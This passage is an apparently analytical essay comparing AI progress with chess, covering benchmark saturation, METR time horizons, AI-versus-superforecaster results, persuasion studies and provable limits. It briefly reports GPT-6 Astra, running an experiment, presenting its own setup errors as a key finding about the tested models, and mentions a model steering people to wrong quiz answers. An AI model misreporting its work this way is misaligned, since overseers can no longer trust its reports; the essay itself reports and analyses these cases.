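The index still needs tests that are hard enough. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on every test would get no index value.

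The scale is also least reliable at the top. Few models have done well on the newest tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those tests are. It also has no mark for perfect performance. Jones could compare Hex networks with a perfect player, but nobody has a perfect model to compare with Astra.

A single overall score also doesn't show what each model is good at. In Lee's figures, Astra scores two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall, with a record 170 for mathematics, but three points lower for software engineering. A harder AI test often measures a different skill, whereas a chess game that starts from a lopsided opening is still chess.

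### Two models that tied on the index

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the clearest example. Six models did tasks taken from the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff, and people graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%.

None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor substitutes for the human graders.

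In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an earlier round of this work, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) define the score as the percentage of items met on a list of requirements for a human employee. They warn that 65% doesn't mean a task is 65% of the way to being automated, because the remaining items may be the hardest. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced results might well have passed this experiment.

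Saturation is probably not the main reason the index missed the 17-point gap, because many tests still leave room for higher scores. On the software test Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. It seems more likely that Epoch AI's tasks depend on kinds of judgement that the index's tests hardly measure. Those tasks come from one organisation, so other employers might find a different gap.

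### Measuring the length of tasks

Another way to keep a scale from filling up is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

This scale has no upper limit in principle, but the supply of long tasks is limited. In January 2026, METR increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March, METR noted that none of its tasks took more than 30 hours and that its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate of its time horizon depends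 heavily on extending a curve beyond the data, as Regan's estimates of a perfect player's rating do.

METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. If that continues, within a year METR will need tasks that take a skilled person about seven working weeks, and timing people on them will be slow and expensive.

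Work without a checkable answer is even harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on such tasks too, but a person has to judge the results.

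Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI models than tasks that take 2. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

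Ho and colleagues found that their joined scale predicts METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, but that doesn't mean it predicts how well models do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from index scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections rest on tests with clear instructions and checkable answers, and real work often has neither. The gap is good evidence against reading an index score as hours of ordinary work, but it doesn't show that the models have stopped improving.

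### Where the comparison with chess fails

Most AI tests have no opponent who can force a tie, so a model that stops making a particular mistake scores higher, as long as the answer key is correct. A perfect score on a large, sound test is therefore strong evidence that the model rarely answers questions of that kind wrong. Two game engines, however, can draw a hundred games while making many small errors.

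A full score can also mean that getting better at a task would be of little further use. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their study because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Fewer failures would still save some checking, but Epoch AI otherwise has little use for a model that makes better basic charts.

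Models that finish the same task may still differ in speed, much as engines differ in how much time they can give up to an opponent. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored only seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

AI models are still far from a full score on most paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people compare the results with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model completed 15.8% of the projects acceptably, up from 2.5% when the index began. But the index counts a project as a success whether the model's work is just as good as the professional's or much better, so a score of 100% would not show how far a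 model had surpassed the professionals.

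## Does chess tell us how far AI can surpass people elsewhere?

Chess is the best-documented case of machines overtaking people, so people often use it to guess how good AI will get at other work. Some expect AI to far surpass people in most fields, as engines have in chess. Others think chess suits machines unusually well, and that in much other work people are already close to the best anyone could do.

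### Is chess special because machines are fast?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that games are a misleading guide to how far AI can surpass people elsewhere. People's main weakness compared with machines is speed, and chess rewards fast calculation so strongly that a person working with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. Most work needs neither fast calculation nor quick reactions. When a task does need speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

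Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that in relatively few fields will AI surpass people by as much as it has in chess. In many others, they think most of the remaining error can't be removed because the outcome is partly random, so people are already near the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it won't meaningfully outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

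A faster worker can do more work on each problem, which the argument about speed leaves out. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, used to think that forecasting depended heavily on judgement that is hard to put into numbers. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for the analysis (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). An AI model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

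Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people get the same speed when they use AI. They compare AI with people who use it, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published a year later, objects that their claim is nearly true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it.

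The reply also describes such teams in chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player used an engine, and he argued until at least 2017 that these teams beat the strongest engines playing alone. According to the reply, the human had stopped contributing anything by about 2013.

Chess experts had often misjudged machines before that. In 1968, the international master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later. This record is a good reason to distrust experts who say machines will never overtake them. It is weaker evidence about forecasting or persuasion, because anyone who cites chess has picked a game that machines eventually won.

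The reply's examples outside games are more relevant to the claim about speed. According to the reply, people's predictions of protein structures levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. People were not near an irreducible limit in either case, even though they had plenty of time.

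### How much better could forecasts get?

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose q is the best probability anyone could give an event in advance, and a forecaster says p. The forecaster's expected score is

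(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part comes from the forecaster's mistake, and the second part remains even if the forecaster is perfect. If q is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and a forecaster who says 80% scores 0.22. If most questions are like this, the best people could already be almost as accurate as any AI will ever be.

But nobody knows q. Suppose today's forecasters give every event in a group a 70% chance, and 70% of them happen. Their average score is 0.21, and that error looks irreducible. Someone who knew more might see that half the events have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. That person's average score would be (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17, so some of the forecasters' error came from what they didn't know.

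The main comparison between AI and the best human forecasters is a benchmark called ForecastBench. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model tested (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, scored 0.081. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

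In July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. These questions often concern one-off events, so they depend more on judgement than questions about economic statistics or share prices.

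The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with come from a single point in time. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The institute adjusts for this statistically, though it says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

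ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current price on its market questions, so they can do well by staying close to it. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August. Among those with enough results, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than chance could explain, given the number of forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Two forecasters who both stay near the price will get similar scores even if one understands the world much better, just as two chess engines of different strength can draw from a level opening.

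Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a match on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
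|---|---|
| third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| first quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the last row is far too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville considers these cups closer to exhibition games than to strict head-to-head tests.

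Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still holds, because AI has roughly matched the best people without clearly outperforming them. But this doesn't show that people are near a limit. Chess engines were also about as good as the world champion for a time, and then kept improving. The prediction will look much better if AI systems with different designs all level off near the human score, even with more computing power and better information, but it will be wrong if their scores keep improving.

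People don't seem to be near the limit in forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate its speed every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in November AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But irreducible errors should fall on both sides, and forecasters can correct errors that keep falling on the same side once they notice them. Some experts doubt that the pattern is real.

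### A guess at the best possible forecaster

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%. It replies to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts about sport and film revenues. In that study, prediction markets did only 3–6% better than simple statistical models. Reeves takes this as a sign that most of the remaining error is irreducible.

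Sport is a poor guide to other events, however, because leagues try to keep it unpredictable so that people will watch. Salary caps and draft rules, for example, make teams more equal. According to the post, prediction markets improved on guessing 50% every time by about 0.04 Brier points in the sports data. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals improved on the same kind of simple baseline by about 0.13.

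The post then uses chess for one estimate of how good a perfect forecaster would be. Engines can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, so the post assumes that the best human forecasters are "three pawns" short of perfect. It converts this to a forecasting score by comparing gaps between strong and very strong forecasters with gaps between chess players. There is no good reason why a pawn should correspond to any particular amount of forecasting skill. Chess positions also have no irreducible error, while the dispute is about how much of it forecasting has. The post describes some of its numbers as napkin maths.

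The post concludes from these analogies that when a market puts an event at 50% and the event happens, the best possible AI would have given it an average probability of 54–62%. Even a 54% average would be useful for betting. A forecaster could reach it by accurately giving half of all events the market puts at 50% a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance. If each bet costs 50 cents and a winning bet pays a dollar, backing the likelier side each time would earn an average of 14 cents per bet before fees. Dominus's figures provide no evidence that any forecaster on ForecastBench can do this yet.

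### Do studies of persuasion test the right thing?

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is harder to test, because a study has to get people to act against their own interests. They criticise the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which measured AI models' persuasiveness, among other skills. Some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. In others, people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly.

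*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 controlled study in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. This is evidence that AI can outdo people at changing opinions. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test the prediction.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. People took a quiz that paid more for correct answers, while either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose right or wrong ones. The model succeeded more often in both cases, and people it steered towards wrong answers earned less. They acted against their own interest, but only for small sums and without realising it, so the experiment resembles a scam more than an attempt to persuade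 someone to do what they know will harm them.

The reply also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. These cases show that the harm can be fatal, but not whether AI is more persuasive than a person would have been, because they include no human comparison.

People can always refuse or end the conversation, which is the closest thing in persuasion to holding a draw in chess. But a machine that can talk to millions of people doesn't need to succeed often. If one conversation in a thousand persuaded someone to hand over their savings, a million conversations would produce a thousand victims. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience. The size of that allowance matters a great deal, because no human persuader could hold a million conversations.

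### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In some tasks we can calculate how far ahead anyone can predict. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson point out that there can be little room to surpass human skill for two opposite reasons. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, couldn't do it well. They look for hard limits in chaotic systems, such as the weather, where small uncertainties grow exponentially. Beyond about ten days ahead, detailed weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the same place.

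The research group AI Impacts works out such a limit for a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces between three round disks of radius R, with a gap of at least L between them. The player wants to keep the ball there for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a part of the surface that is tilted differently, by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. After it has travelled a distance L to the next disk, its path is off by at least

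d × 2L/R

With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, 2L/R is 5. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and after N bounces it is at least d × 5^N. Once it exceeds the radius of a disk, a ball that was heading for the centre might miss the disk completely.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| a tenth of a millimetre | 4 |
| a thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
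| the width of an atom | 12 |

A player a million times more precise gains only eight bounces. Quantum uncertainty rules out going much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom makes its speed less certain. This limit applies to a superintelligence too.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that professionals avoid the disks. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's article similarly notes that people also cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes. A limit on prediction therefore doesn't always limit results, because a skilled player can steer towards situations that are easier to predict. When Leela plays a rook down, it instead steers towards positions that its opponent will find difficult.

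Another reader suggests that chaotic systems should be easy to steer, since a tiny push can have a large effect. Others reply that this works only for someone who can keep measuring the system and correcting its course. That helps a pinball player, who controls the flippers, but not a forecaster who has to predict the winner of next year's election and can't influence the result.

### When there are too many options to count

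Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superintelligence, is associated with a broader argument against assuming limits. In this argument, a domain is "rich" if it has too many possible strategies for people to search and its known rules don't let people prove that a given goal can't be achieved. Tic-tac-toe on paper isn't rich, and Yudkowsky accepts in *Superintelligent* that even a superintelligence couldn't beat correct play.

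A player could beat a real person at chess by means other than good moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists annoying the opponent, bribing them, moving the pieces while they aren't looking, and sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if the opponent had cheated. Any of these could produce a winner in a game that would otherwise be drawn.

The argument is right that a limit inside a game's rules doesn't apply outside them, which counts against treating the difficulty of winning without a queen as a limit on superintelligence in general. But it doesn't show how much more a superintelligence could achieve. We often don't know where the limit is in a rich domain, but that doesn't mean it is far away. A field can have too many options to list and only a few good ones. Chess has far more positions than anyone can search, and nobody can score more than a win. People also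 know about bribery and cheating, and guard against them.

Superhuman ability doesn't tell us where the limit is either. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* notes that an AI can play far better than any human and still have strange weak spots, like KataGo's.

### A limit people believed and a limit someone proved

Multiplication is a clearer example of the difference between a presumed limit and a proved one. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Better methods need only about n log n, and David Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that many people believed this was the best possible. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that month that takes very slightly fewer steps.

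The improvement is tiny, but it shows that the supposed limit was only a limit of the known methods. The result doesn't establish how much further the number of steps can fall. Any method has to read every digit, so it needs at least about n steps, but n log n is still well above that.

OpenAI published a similar improvement for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. In November it settled how many steps the transform needs in a linear circuit, a standard model in which each step adds two earlier values or multiplies a value by a fixed number. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) describes the computer-checked proof, which shows that about n√(log n) steps are enough and that no linear circuit can do it in substantially fewer.

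For a million values, log n is about 20 (using base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the number of steps falls to less than a quarter of n log n, ignoring constant factors. Those factors may be large enough to cancel the saving in practice. An AI looking for a better circuit within this model could improve only those factors, however intelligent it was. Like a limit in chess, the proof holds only under its own rules, and it doesn't cover methods that multiply two input values together.

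### Better ideas that wait for slow work

Even where work could be much better, other steps can delay the benefits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but companies still have to test the drugs on people, which takes years. Suppose, for illustration, that discovery takes two years and testing eight. An AI that found drugs twice as fast would shorten the whole process from ten years to nine, and one that found them instantly would shorten it only to eight. Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as a reason to ask how to make testing faster and more efficient,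 rather than as a fixed limit.

This argument differs from the one about irreducible error because it allows that AI might become far better than people at discovering drugs. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers the agents wrote.

### Four questions to ask of any field

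Whether another field will resemble chess depends more on what extra skill can achieve there than on how difficult the field is. It matters whether the score is bounded, whether anyone has proved where the limit is or people only believe it exists, whether an opponent can force a tie, and whether small gains in skill still improve results.

| Field | Bounded score? | Proved limit? | Can an opponent force a tie? | Do small gains still pay? |
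|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess from the normal start | yes | no, the draw is only a belief | probably | rarely between top engines, often against weaker players |
| forecasting | yes | no | no, but an accurate market price removes the profit | yes, over many decisions |
| persuading one person | yes | no | the person can refuse | yes, if repeated with many people |
| predicting the simplified pinball | yes | yes, about 12 bounces | there is no opponent | very little near the limit |
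| Fourier transform with linear circuits | yes | yes, apart from constant factors | there is no opponent | yes, if the calculation is common enough |

A bounded score can also leave out much of the skill that matters. Forecasters usually estimate whether something will happen, but someone choosing a policy needs to know how it would change the outcome. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. He also reports that experts think AI is still behind the best superforecasters.

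The institute is now studying these questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible with a real election. A very good forecaster might also think of a danger, such as a new pandemic, before anyone writes a question about it, and scores on existing questions would not measure that.

The answers for a field can change as more people use AI. If every trader in a prediction market used the same excellent forecaster, the price would already reflect its forecasts, so no trader could profit from them. The traders would all be tied if judged by their profits, but anyone using the price to make a decision would have a better forecast than before.
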